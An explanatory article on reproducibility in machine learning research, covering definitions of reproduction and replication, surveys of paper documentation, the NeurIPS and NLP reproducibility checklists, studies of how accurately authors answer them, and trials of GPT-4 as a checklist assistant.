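# Reproducibility in machine learning research: checklists, code policies, replication challenges and what they changed

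## What reproducibility means in machine learning and how the programme began

Reproducibility in machine learning research means that other people can repeat a published experiment with the same data and the same code or method and obtain similar results. Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to examples. Nearly all its papers rest on experiments. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, classed 52,328 of the 56,800 papers at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 as empirical. From 2018 the organisers of those conferences tried to make such experiments easier to check. They invited volunteers to redo experiments from new papers, urged authors to release code, and asked them to fill in reproducibility checklists, which are forms for stating whether a paper gives particular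 details of its method, data, code and statistics.

Scientists in other fields already had the same worry. In a 2016 *Nature* survey, more than 70% of researchers reported that they had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment, and over half had failed to reproduce one of their own. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites that survey at the start of its account of the programme at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), a leading machine learning conference.

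### How a machine-learning paper makes its case

Suppose a group invents a new method for naming the bird in a photograph. The group gathers photographs that experts have already labelled and divides them into a training set, a validation set and a test set. A program adjusts the numbers inside the model, a little at a time, until the model's answers mostly match the labels in the training set. The group uses the validation set to compare hyperparameters, the settings that a person chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each adjustment goes). It doesn't use the test set until the end. The finished model's score is the percentage of test photographs in which it names the bird correctly, say 94%.

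By itself 94% means little, since the photographs might be easy. So the group also trains an existing method, called a baseline, and scores it on the same photographs. If the baseline gets 92%, the group can write a paper claiming that the new method is better, citing the two-point gap as evidence. Most groups would do this on a benchmark, a public dataset with a fixed test set and an agreed way of scoring, so that readers can compare numbers across papers. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) write that the comparison is often informal, with authors printing the better numbers in bold and the method with more bold numbers being judged the better one.

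The score also depends on chance. Training usually starts from random numbers and goes through the photographs in random order. The random seed is the number that fixes those choices. Using the same method, the Lisbon model might reach 94.0% with one seed and 93.4% with another.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Authors submit by a deadline, anonymous reviewers read and score the papers, the authors reply, and the organisers accept a fraction. NeurIPS received 6,743 submissions in 2019 and accepted 21.1%. Authors whose papers are accepted hand in a final version, called the camera-ready, some months after the first submission. Reviewers judge papers mostly by reading them. The *Author Guide* (2021) of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) encouraged authors to attach source code but did not require reviewers to look at it.

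Reviewers' judgements also vary a good deal. In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Neil Lawrence and Corinna Cortes, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate groups of reviewers. The groups disagreed on 25.9% of those papers, and of the papers one group accepted, the other rejected 57%. So acceptance at a good conference is some evidence that a paper is interesting and well argued, but rather weak evidence that its results can be reproduced.

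### Reproducing a result and replicating a claim

Suppose a group in Toronto downloads the Lisbon code and photographs, trains the model and gets 93.8%. It has reproduced the result. A group in Nairobi instead writes its own program from the description in the paper, photographs Kenyan birds, and checks whether the new method still beats the baseline. This is replication, an independent test of a published claim with new code, new data or both. The Nairobi score might be only 81% because the photographs are harder to classify, but the claim would still hold if the baseline scored 78% on them.

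A result can pass the Toronto test and fail the Nairobi one. Suppose some test photographs accidentally ended up in the Lisbon training set, a mistake known as data leakage, so the model had already seen the answers. The Toronto group, running the same code on the same files, repeats the mistake and also gets 94%, but the Nairobi group has a chance of discovering it. Reproduction is still worth doing first. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, notes that if researchers cannot recover a result on the original data, they have little reason to expect it on new data.

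Reproduction and replication are harder to tell apart when authors release no code. A group that rewrites the program from the paper and runs it on the original photographs is following the same method, which sounds like reproduction, but with new code, which sounds like replication. Researchers classify such cases differently. Pineau and colleagues use "reproducible" only when the data and the analytical tools are both the same. Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, define reproducibility as an independent team's ability to get the same results with the same method, using the original team's documentation, and divide it into three degrees.

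| What the new team uses | Pineau and colleagues | Gundersen and Kjensmo | Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, original data | Reproducible | Experiment reproducible (R1) | Reproducibility |
| New code, original data | Robust | Data reproducible (R2) | Replicability |
| Original code, new data | Replicable | No term | Replicability or adaptability |
| New code, new data | Generalisable | Method reproducible (R3) | Replicability |

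The terminology can be inconsistent even within a single document. In the preprint of the NeurIPS report, a chart labels new code on the original data "Reproducible", while the text beside it defines this as "robust". Coakley and colleagues make no distinction between reproducibility and replication.

In Gundersen and Kjensmo's scheme, a team moving from R1 to R3 needs less from the original authors and learns more from a success. If the Toronto group reruns the Lisbon code on the Lisbon data with the same supporting software, the output should match exactly, and only the hardware can explain a difference. A match therefore supports little beyond that one program on that one dataset. If the Nairobi group reaches the same conclusion with its own code and bird data, the method itself is the likely cause. But when an author publishes only a description, others have to rebuild the experiment,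 and readers cannot directly check whether the original numbers were sound.

Raff and colleagues sorted 101 papers published since 2017 that described themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and found that they covered eight subjects. Only 45.5% of the papers dealt mainly with getting a result again, whether by the original team (12.9%), by another team with the original code and data (16.8%), or by another team with different code or data (15.8%). The largest group, 19.8%, dealt with how to decide which of two models is better. Others studied researchers' incentives, the upkeep of code as software changes, or errors in data labels. So when an author writes that machine learning has a reproducibility problem, readers have to check which problem the author means.

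### Why computer experiments fail to repeat

Pineau and colleagues list reasons why researchers struggle to repeat computer science experiments, even though files, unlike lab animals, can be copied. They grant that experiments on machines built by humans should be much easier to repeat.

Missing code is the simplest obstacle to reproducing a result. *Machine Learning Reproducibility* (Pineau and Sinha, 2019) surveyed 50 papers from 2018 on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and found that 55% linked to code. For the rest, readers had only the text, which often leaves out details. Of the papers surveyed, 90% gave all the hyperparameters of their own method, but only 60% gave all those of the baselines, and 20% explained how the settings were chosen. A reader who doesn't know the baseline's learning rate has to guess it, and testing each guess takes a training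 run. The reader also can't tell whether the baseline was tuned as hard as the new method, and so whether the new method scored higher because of its idea or because of extra tuning.

Even a team that has the code may get different results by chance, because it may use a different random seed, and even with the same seed a different machine may round numbers differently. A few repeated runs and an ordinary statistical test would show whether a difference between results is larger than this noise. In Pineau and Sinha's sample, 5% of the papers had a significance test.

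Selective reporting can also inflate a result. Suppose the Lisbon model's score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of half a point. If the group trains it five times and reports the best run, that run will on average score about 0.6 points above the model's mean (the expected maximum of five draws from a normal distribution is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean). If the group ran the baseline only once, more than a quarter of its two-point gap could come from reporting the best run. This can happen without any dishonesty, and readers can't detect it from the final table alone.

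Publishing habits let such errors persist. Pineau and colleagues observe that journals and conferences prefer positive results and that a researcher needs far less evidence to publish a new finding than to overturn an old one.

### The survey that set the tone

Gundersen and Kjensmo, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, measured how much authors leave out of their papers. They took 400 papers, 100 each from the 2013 and 2016 editions of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and the 2014 and 2016 editions of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference. They chose all but 50 at random. Of the 400, 325 reported experiments.

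For each paper they marked 16 items as present or absent, in three groups:

- **Method:** the problem, the goal, the research method, the research questions, and pseudocode (a step-by-step outline of the algorithm).
- **Data:** the training, validation and test sets, and the raw results.
- **Experiment:** the hypothesis, the prediction, the method's code, the experiment's code, the hardware, the software, and the setup with its hyperparameters.

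None of the papers had every item. As a softer measure the two researchers took the share of items present in each group and averaged the three shares:

R1D = (Method + Data + Experiment) / 3

A paper with public training and test data, but no validation data and no results, scores 0.5 on Data. The average R1D over the 325 papers was 0.24, so authors documented about a quarter of what Gundersen and Kjensmo thought a second team would need. The average rose from 0.21 for the 2013 and 2014 papers to 0.27 for the 2016 papers, a small but statistically significant gain. The gain came from better documentation of experiments; the score for Method stayed at 0.26.

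The survey is remembered for the zero, which is its weakest result. For several items, Gundersen and Kjensmo gave credit only for an explicit mention, so a paper that described its problem well without calling it a problem got none. According to Coakley and colleagues' later tabulation of the same 400 papers, only five explicitly named their research method. Every strict version of the test required that item, so at most five papers could have passed, however good their code and data. Gundersen and Kjensmo call the strict scores "not very informative" for a survey of this kind.

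In Coakley and colleagues' tabulation, 29 of the 325 experimental papers shared open code for the method, 18 shared code for the experiments, 12 shared results, and 89 described the hardware. Gundersen and Kjensmo concluded that documentation this thin makes most of the reported results irreproducible, but they inferred this without trying to rerun any of the experiments.

### From a course project to a conference programme

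The effort to change this had already begun when the survey came out. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University and at Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal, coordinated the first reproducibility challenge, an open invitation to redo experiments from papers submitted to ICLR 2018. She and three colleagues announced it on 6 October 2017, after discussions at a workshop that summer. They wanted graduate students to do it as a final course project, and they picked ICLR because its submissions were already public during review. On the challenge's web page, McGill University's *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge*, they told participants to think of themselves as inspectors and asked them not to return a simple pass or fail. They also warned that authors do not always build or tune baselines carefully, so a student without the computing power for the main experiment could still usefully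 redo the baseline.

Gundersen and Kjensmo's survey appeared at the AAAI conference in New Orleans in February 2018. Matthew Hutson covered the meeting for *Science* in *Artificial intelligence faces reproducibility crisis*, blaming the crisis on unpublished code and on results that shift with training conditions. He described how Peter Henderson of McGill University had shown that programs that learn by trial and error are highly sensitive to the exact code, random numbers and hyperparameters used.

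In her talk *Reproducible, Reusable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning* at NeurIPS on 5 December 2018, Pineau quoted a National Science Foundation report that describes reproducibility as a "minimum necessary condition" for believing a finding. The checklist dates from the same conference, and authors tried an early version on the camera-ready papers due in January 2019.

NeurIPS 2019 was the first conference to combine a code policy, a checklist and a reproducibility challenge, with Pineau and Koustuv Sinha of McGill as reproducibility chairs. The organisers expected authors to release code for accepted papers with new algorithms, but did not enforce this. They required all authors to complete the checklist at submission in May and again for the camera-ready version in October. On 31 October they opened a new round of the challenge, this time on accepted papers.

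Other conferences followed over the next four years:

- **2021:** AAAI and IJCAI introduced checklists. IJCAI (2020) drew its own on those of AAAI and NeurIPS and on Pineau and colleagues' report.
- **2022:** ICLR chose a lighter option, an optional statement of up to a page in which authors point readers to the parts of the paper, appendix or code that would help them reproduce it.
- **2023:** The International Conference on Machine Learning brought in guidelines modelled on a newer NeurIPS checklist. ICML told authors to check their papers against them and asked reviewers to take them into account.

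The challenge continued as the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge and went through eight editions. The organisers announced in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that it would be an official track of the 2026 conference, in Sydney from 6 to 13 December. No major machine-learning conference had given the challenge its own track before.

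## The reproducibility checklist and its first trial at NeurIPS 2019

Pineau's interest in a checklist came partly from watching her own students get stuck. In Meta AI's *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility* (2019), she recalled that students at McGill had tried to improve another laboratory's reinforcement-learning method and could not get it to work. After reading papers and code and writing to the authors, they learned that they needed some "creative manipulations" to get near the published results. She thought other groups could have spared them most of that guessing by writing down what they had done.

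NeurIPS 2019 used version 1.2 of the checklist, dated 27 March 2019. It has 17 items in three groups, and authors stated for each item whether their paper included it.

### The seventeen items

Three items apply to any model or algorithm in the paper. The first is a clear description of the method and its mathematical setting, which a reader without the code needs to rebuild it. The second is an analysis of complexity, or how running time, memory and the amount of data needed grow with the size of the problem. This helps a reader judge in advance whether a method that works on ten thousand photographs is practical on ten million. The third is a link to the source code with a list of its dependencies, the other software it needs to run. Without this list, code often fails on a new machine or gives different results with a newer library.

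Three more items cover theoretical claims: a statement of the result, an explanation of its assumptions, and a complete proof. A theorem may guarantee that a training procedure finds the best possible model, but only if the error surface is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. Neural networks don't meet that condition, so a reader who isn't told about it may wrongly apply the guarantee to them.

The other eleven items concern the figures and tables that present experimental results.

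| Authors state whether the paper gives | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| How they collected the data, and how much | Readers can't judge whether the sample is large or typical |
| A link to the dataset or simulator | Another team uses different data and can't explain a different score |
| Any excluded data and any pre-processing | Authors can raise a score by dropping hard examples |
| How they divided the data into training, validation and test sets | Readers can't spot data leakage |
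| The hyperparameters: range tried, method of choosing, final values | Another team guesses the settings, and nobody can see how much tuning the method got |
| The exact number of evaluation runs | A lucky run passes for a typical one |
| How they ran the experiments | Another team follows a different procedure without knowing it |
| A definition of the measure or statistic | Two teams calculate "accuracy" in different ways |
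| Clearly defined error bars | Readers can't tell what spread the bars show |
| An average and a measure of variation | A gap smaller than the noise looks like progress |
| The computing infrastructure | Readers can't tell what a repeat would cost, or whether hardware explains a difference |

The item on error bars matters in practice. If the Lisbon group's five runs have a standard deviation of half a point, the standard error of the mean, which measures how precisely those runs pin down the average, is about 0.22 points. Either is acceptable as an error bar, but if the caption doesn't say which one it is, a reader can misjudge the noise by a factor of two.

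The hyperparameter item combines three requests, so an author who lists the final settings but not the range of values tried can't answer it accurately in one word. Many authors were probably in this position, since Pineau and Sinha's survey of 2018 papers found that far more authors gave their settings than explained how they chose them.

Pineau and colleagues list code errors and over-claiming (drawing conclusions that the experiments don't support) among the reasons why results fail to repeat, but their checklist has no item for either. All 17 items concern what is in the paper, so a group whose experiment suffered from data leakage could truthfully tick every box and still report a wrong score.

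### Pilots, surgeons and medical journals

Pineau and colleagues trace the idea of using checklists to aviation. In 1935 a prototype Boeing aircraft crashed, killing two expert pilots. According to *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations*, the crew had not released the gust lock, which left the elevators unusable, and Boeing then wrote checklists so that pilots would not miss such steps. The World Health Organization launched its surgical safety checklist in 2008, and *Training in robotic surgery, replicating the airline industry* reports that inpatient complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% after hospitals began using it.

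These successes are weaker support for a checklist on scientific papers than they look. A pilot reads the list before take-off, in time to release the lock, but an author who reads it on the day of the deadline has already run the experiments. If the group trained its model only once, the author has no time to do four more runs for the error bars and can only admit the gap.

CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a closer precedent. It is a set of standards for reporting randomised medical trials, built around a checklist of what a trial report should contain, which has 30 items in the 2025 edition. Many journals endorse it, so researchers can compare the trials in those journals with trials published elsewhere. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, pooled 50 such evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trials in endorsing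 journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting. For example, they were 81% more likely to explain adequately how the researchers hid upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients.

Pineau and colleagues cite this review as showing that CONSORT was effective and improved reporting on 22 items, which overstates the evidence. Only five of the 25 differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level that Turner and colleagues used. None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the differences may simply reflect more careful editors at the journals that endorse CONSORT. Three of the review's authors also belonged to the CONSORT group's executive. The group has since acknowledged in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) that "a causal effect cannot be proven".

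A third source, the reporting checklist that the *Nature* journals use for the life sciences, had the most influence on the wording of the machine-learning checklist. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) describes how those journals made their checklist mandatory for papers submitted after 1 May 2013. Authors completed it while revising, when they could still act on it. NeurIPS asked for its checklist at first submission as well.

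### What authors answered in 2019

After the trial run on the 2018 camera-ready papers, the organisers clarified some wording and cut a few redundant questions. In 2019 authors answered the checklist in the conference's submission software, choosing "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each item, with an optional comment box. They answered it at submission in May and again with the camera-ready papers in October, so the organisers could see what had changed, although a changed answer might reflect the reviewers' comments or the authors' own further work.

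Authors answered yes for 97% of submissions when asked whether they had clearly described their method, and for 89% when asked whether they had described how they ran their experiments. Theory papers, about 9% of submissions, account for most of the remaining 11% on the second question. Pineau and Sinha report that 88% said they had described their computing infrastructure. A few years earlier, Gundersen and Kjensmo had found hardware descriptions in only 27% of experimental papers. Those papers came from different conferences, but the difference is large enough to raise doubts about how strictly authors read the question.

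Three items about statistics gave the oddest results:

| Item | Yes | No | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition of the measure or statistics | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| Results with an average and a measure of variation | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Clearly defined error bars | 49% | 15% | 36% |

The 11% in the top row is about what one would expect from theory papers, but the 36% in the bottom row is more than they would explain. Even if every author who called the first item inapplicable also called error bars inapplicable, that leaves 25% of submissions, around 1,700 papers, whose authors agreed that they had measurements to define but said error bars did not apply.

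Pineau and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Some authors probably read "error bars" literally, as marks on a graph, and had only tables. That can't explain every case, because 29% also marked the item on averages and variation "not applicable", and that item applies equally to tables. Others had presumably trained each model once and saw no spread to report. The accurate answer for them was "no", since their results were still subject to noise they hadn't measured.

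The checklist items at least captured different information. Pineau and Sinha found weak to moderate associations between the answers to each pair of questions, so a "yes" on one item was a poor guide to the answers on the others.

Reviewers were less enthusiastic. Asked whether the checklist answers had been useful for evaluating the submission, 34% said yes.

### Why "yes" answers went with acceptance

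For many checklist items, papers whose authors answered "yes" were more likely to be accepted. Answering "no" was not associated with a higher acceptance rate on any item. These data are not enough to conclude that the checklist rewarded good practice or improved the papers.

The same pattern can appear even if error bars have no effect on acceptance. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers from groups with many computers and 1,000 from groups with few. Groups with many computers can repeat their runs more easily, so 80% of their papers have a "yes" for error bars, against 40% of the others. Their papers also have bigger experiments, so reviewers, who ignore error bars, accept 30% of them and 12% of the others. Reviewers then accept 288 of the 1,200 papers with a "yes" (24%) and 132 of the 800 without (16.5%), so error bars appear to have helped.

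The 2019 data suggest that affiliation may matter in this way. Authors from industry linked to code at submission less often than academics did, yet reviewers accepted more of their papers. Pineau and colleagues warn that they cannot rule out other explanations, such as a paper's topic or what reviewers in that area expect. They also found a higher acceptance rate for papers that answered "not applicable" to some of the items about figures and tables, and could not explain it.

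A more basic obstacle to measuring the checklist's effect is that in 2019 every author had to complete it, so we can't see how the same papers would have been written without it. Comparing papers with "yes" answers to papers with "no" answers compares two different kinds of paper, and would at best tell us something about what reviewers like.

Reviewers who called the checklist useful also gave higher scores. Pineau and colleagues take this as a sign that the checklist helps both reviewers and authors, but a reviewer who already likes a careful, well-written paper will tend to like its checklist too.

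### The verdict and six open questions

Their overall conclusion is more cautious. "We do not have concluding evidence", they write, that the checklist, the code policy or the reproducibility challenge affected the quality of submitted or published work. They do list encouraging signs, including a rise of nearly 40% in submissions that year, which they take to mean that the new requirements had not scared authors away. That inference is fair, though NeurIPS submissions were normally growing at that rate at the time.

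They left six questions open:

1. What is the long-term value of the code that authors submit, for example to people who build on the work?
2. How do incentives, such as cash, free registration or badges, change the number of people who join the reproducibility challenge and the quality of their work?
3. What do authors themselves gain from using the checklist?
4. How accurate are their answers, item by item?
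5. Does the checklist measurably improve the final paper, in the soundness of its results or the clarity of its writing?
6. Does it make reviewing more reliable, with reviewers agreeing more often, or more efficient?

In 2021, with a checklist in place, the NeurIPS programme chairs repeated the 2014 experiment in which two committees judged the same papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, compared with 25.9% in 2014, and that about half the accepted papers would change if the process were run again. Other things changed in the seven years between the experiments, so the difference can't be attributed to the checklist. If the checklist did make decisions more consistent, the gain was too small to stand out.

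Measuring the checklist's effect on papers calls for a controlled experiment, which Pineau and Sinha listed among their next steps in December 2019. The organisers would give the form to a random half of authors, and people who don't know which authors received it would assess the papers. Biologists have run this kind of experiment. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a way of getting authors to follow the ARRIVE guidelines, a reporting standard for animal experiments. A later review, *Quality of Reporting in Preclinical Urethral Tissue Engineering Studies*, summarises a randomised trial in which requiring authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist at submission did not improve adherence in the articles. The field and the form are different, but NeurIPS made the same kind of demand in 2019, so the result is a good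 reason not to assume that a compulsory form works.

### From a reproducibility form to a general one

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring a statement of each paper's broader impact on society. The 2021 programme chairs merged this statement and the reproducibility checklist into a single NeurIPS Paper Checklist. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) describes it as covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. The chairs took some of the wording directly from the 2019 checklist and drew on other documents for the rest, including guidance on documenting datasets.

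The chairs also moved the checklist into the template file in which authors write their papers, and the answers appeared at the end of the submitted document, after the references. They hoped that authors would notice the questions while still working, which partly fixes the problem of the list arriving too late. Authors could leave the checklist out of the published version. Other organisers borrowed the new form. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for language processing conferences, based its own checklist largely on it.

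The broader scope left less room for experimental detail. Only four of the 18 questions in the 2022 version (NeurIPS, 2022) were specifically about experiments. Authors had to say whether they provided code, data and instructions, gave the training details, reported error bars, and stated the computing resources used. The checklist no longer had separate questions about the number of runs, excluded data or the definition of the measure. It now covered over-claiming, since authors had to say whether the claims in their abstract and introduction matched what the paper had shown. They also had to say whether they discussed the work's limitations. Other questions covered licences, consent and the pay of crowdworkers. A written justification was optional.

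The current form, in the template from NeurIPS (2026), has 16 questions and is stricter about how authors answer:

- Authors must write a justification of one or two sentences after every answer, even "N/A".
- The checklist, revised if necessary, appears with the published paper, so any reader can compare the answers with the text.
- The organisers reject a submission without review if the checklist is missing.

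Much of the lost detail has come back as guidance under the questions. Authors who report error bars should say what source of variation the bars capture, such as the random starting point or the division of the data, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors should also disclose whether the whole project, including failed attempts left out of the paper, used more computing than the reported experiments. No other item in any version comes closer to addressing selective reporting. A new question requires authors to describe any use of large language models that is an important or unusual part of the method.

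The guidance also addresses the 2019 confusion over "N/A", but leaves some ambiguity. Under the question on statistical significance, "N/A" means that the paper has no experiments, so an author who trained a model once should now answer "no". Yet the general instructions at the top of the form also allow "N/A" to mean "Not Available", so an author with a single run could reasonably choose it.

Authors can still answer "no" without automatic rejection if they explain why, and the template gives the computation needed for extra runs as one example of a good reason. The organisers don't require code, but they do require "some reasonable avenue" by which others could reproduce or verify the work, which for a large language model can be access to a hosted version. The organisers warn that reviewers will look unfavourably on a "no" to the question of whether the paper discloses enough to reproduce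 its main results.

It is less clear how much weight the answers carry in review. According to the template, reviewers will use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to "feel free" to use it as a tool and says they needn't read the supplementary material, where authors may have put the details that a "yes" refers to.

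## How accurately authors answer checklists

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, checked authors' checklist answers against the text of 15 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022. They drew ten papers at random, added five to get enough research on human subjects, and looked only at "yes" answers. Of 119 such answers, 103 (86.6%) were right and 16 were wrong, or about one wrong answer per paper. One image recognition paper, for example, had a "yes" for discussing its potential negative effects on society, but its paragraph on broader impacts covered only benefits.

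With so few answers, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 21%. One person labelled all the answers and accepted the authors' word where the details were unfamiliar, which would hide some errors. Some mismatches may have arisen because authors revised the paper after filling in the form. An error rate of this size would still matter to a reviewer who trusted the form instead of reading the paper, because wrong answers look the same as right ones.

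### Forms ticked "yes" from top to bottom

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, had far more answers but could not compare them with the papers, because the data they received had no titles or authors. They analysed the forms for 10,405 submissions to four natural language processing (NLP) conferences (EMNLP 2020 and the 2021 editions of EMNLP, NAACL and ACL). NLP organisers introduced the checklist in 2020, taking many of its items from Pineau's. Authors had to complete it to submit a paper but could answer "no". Reviewers could see the answers, which were not made public.

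Reviewers accepted papers with more "yes" answers at a higher rate. If we group the papers by their number of "yes" answers, a straight line accounts for about half the variation in acceptance rates between the groups (r² = 0.53), and for less within any single conference. As with the NeurIPS 2019 answers, the correlation may arise because research teams with more computers have better papers and more to report.

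The 664 submissions (6.4%) with "yes" for every item were an exception to the trend. Their acceptance rates were 3 to 10 percentage points below the average, depending on the conference, although the trend would predict the highest rates. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of their authors ticked "yes" throughout just to get past the form.

New data could explain part of the shortfall. One item asks whether the paper describes how its authors collected any new data, and reviewers accepted papers with new data less often even when the answer was "yes". That would put an honest all-"yes" paper about three points below the average acceptance rate. The actual shortfall was about seven points, so careless answering is a likely explanation for the rest, though nobody has checked those papers.

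One item on the form could help detect careless answers. Nearly every paper describes its method, so nearly every honest author should answer "yes" to the item about that, and 96.3% did. The item can catch authors who click "no" or "N/A" for everything, but not those who click "yes" for everything, which was far more common. NAACL also let authors leave items blank. The whole form was blank for 7.2% of its submissions, and those papers were accepted at a rate 24.1 points below average.

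Most authors seem to have read the questions, since their answers changed when the wording did. The 2020 EMNLP form had a question about a specialised measure of how performance changes with the number of hyperparameter settings tried. The 2021 version covered any summary statistics, such as a mean or error bars. The share of "yes" answers changed by 27.3 percentage points, the largest shift in the data apart from those at NAACL, where authors could skip questions.

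### What authors said about code and data

Authors have little to gain from understating what they did, so a "no" is generally easier to believe than a "yes". On the NLP forms, authors claimed to link to code in only 45.9% of submissions. That figure is probably too high, because comments on the forms show that some people answered "yes" when they only planned to release code after acceptance. Reviewers at NeurIPS 2019 could confirm only some of the authors' code claims. Assuming the same proportion of the NLP claims were accurate, Magnusson and colleagues estimate that the true share might be 32.8%.

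Reviewers at NAACL and ACL rated each paper's reproducibility from 1 to 5. Papers with a code link scored 0.30 higher than papers without one, the widest gap for any checklist item, but the two groups had nearly the same acceptance rate.

Papers with new data made up 44.5% of submissions. Their acceptance rate was 5.1 points lower than that of other papers, and reviewers rated them 2.4% lower for reproducibility. Magnusson and colleagues think that datasets may actually be harder to reproduce, and that NLP researchers tend to value building models over collecting data. Poor reporting on the checklist's other data items doesn't explain the gap, since authors with new data gave details such as the number of examples at high rates.

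For 650 of the papers with new data (14.1%), authors answered on the checklist that they did not describe how they had collected it. Reviewers still accepted 28.9% of the papers that neither described the collection nor shared the data. The checklist never asked directly whether a paper had new data, so Magnusson and colleagues inferred that it did whenever the answer was "yes" or "no" rather than "N/A". Some authors' comments showed that they had picked "no" for items that didn't apply to them, so the 650 probably include a few papers with no new data.

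### Contradictions and one-line explanations

EMNLP 2025 published the checklists of its accepted papers, so outsiders could study authors' explanations as well as their answers. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) covers 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers, with 1,809 in the main track and 1,405 in Findings, a second tier of accepted papers. A language model extracted the answers from the PDFs, and a hand check of 2,911 items found three errors.

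By 2025 the NLP form covered ethics as well as reproducibility. Most parts begin with a question about whether the topic applies, such as whether the authors ran computational experiments, followed by questions about details. Authors must point to a section of the paper for each "yes" to a detailed question and explain each "no".

In the main track, 2,074 "no" answers needed an explanation. Authors left 213 of the explanations blank and wrote ten words or fewer in another 721. Jinnath and Zhao count both kinds as poor or bad-faith, which gives their headline figure of 44.9%. Only the blank ones, about a tenth of the total, clearly deserve that description. For example, "We trained each model once" is only five words long but fully explains missing error bars. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that word count is an imperfect way to judge a short answer. One of their examples of a brief explanation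 is that the question doesn't apply, which suggests that its author should have ticked "N/A".

Contradictions are better evidence of careless answering, because identifying them requires no judgement about quality. If an author answers that the paper has no experiments and then that it describes the experimental setup, at least one answer must be wrong. The study's abstract gives the share of contradictory forms as 6%, but its main text gives 281 of 1,809 main-track forms, or 15.5%. The share in Findings was 18.1%.

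| Part of the form | What it asks about | Main-track forms with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| A | Limitations and potential risks | 0 |
| B | Code, data and models used or created: credit, licences, privacy, documentation, data statistics | 171 (9.5%) |
| C | Experiments: computing resources, setup and hyperparameters, statistics, software | 50 (2.8%) |
| D | Human annotators: instructions, pay, consent, ethics approval | 77 (4.3%) |
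| E | Use of AI assistants | 12 (0.7%) |

Some forms had contradictions in more than one part. Part B had the most, which may be partly due to its wording. Its first question is whether the authors used or created "scientific artifacts". An author who doesn't think of a borrowed dataset as an artifact would answer "no", and then truthfully answer that the paper credits the people who made it. Jinnath and Zhao attribute the contradictions to carelessness, but the first remedy they propose is to change the form so that answering "no" to the first question disables the detailed ones.

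Authors did comparatively well on Part C, the core of the form for reproducibility. It had some of the highest rates of "yes" answers, and its "no" answers had the lowest share of blank or brief explanations. Even so, no more than 75% of the explanations for any question on the form were longer ones.

Much of the study's criticism concerns ethics. It reports that 53% of authors dismissed the question on potential risks, and that 17.1% of the "no" answers to that question had no explanation, the highest share on the form. Jinnath and Zhao think no author should dismiss it, since language models can do well-documented harm, but an author who made a grammar parser slightly faster might reasonably do so. They also fault authors for rarely answering "yes" to the questions on human annotators, but "N/A" is the correct answer for a paper that used none. These complaints may justify changing the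 ethics questions, but they have little bearing on whether anyone could repeat the experiments.

Jinnath and Zhao left the "yes" answers, 57.8% of those in the main track, largely untested. They linked the answers to the sections that authors cited but did not systematically check whether those sections contained the information. They found 132 forms on which authors repeatedly cited the same few sections, including one with more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. This makes a reviewer's job harder, but it doesn't prove that the answers are false, since a single section on experiments can properly answer many questions.

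Magnusson and colleagues had recommended publishing the forms to make authors more accountable. As far as Jinnath and Zhao know, the EMNLP 2025 authors were aware that theirs would be public. The contradictions occurred anyway, though private forms may have had even more.

### Using a language model to check the answers

Liu and Shah did their hand check mainly to see whether a language model could do the same job. They gave GPT-4 the same 119 questions along with the relevant sections of each paper, which they picked out by hand because the model couldn't take in a whole paper. GPT-4 was right 86.6% of the time, by coincidence the same rate as the authors. It disputed 12 of the authors' 16 wrong answers and 9 of their 103 right ones, so more than half of its 21 objections pointed to a real mistake. Half of GPT-4's errors came on questions that couldn't be answered from the text it received,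 for instance because the evidence was in a figure.

In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) describe a larger trial of the idea at NeurIPS 2024. Before the submission deadline, authors could volunteer to send their paper and completed checklist to an assistant built on GPT-4. For each of the 15 questions in turn, the assistant gave the model the authors' answer and justification, the conference's guidelines and up to 15,000 words of the paper. The model wrote comments and a score, and authors saw the score as either "no significant concerns" or "needs improvement". Reviewers did not see the results.

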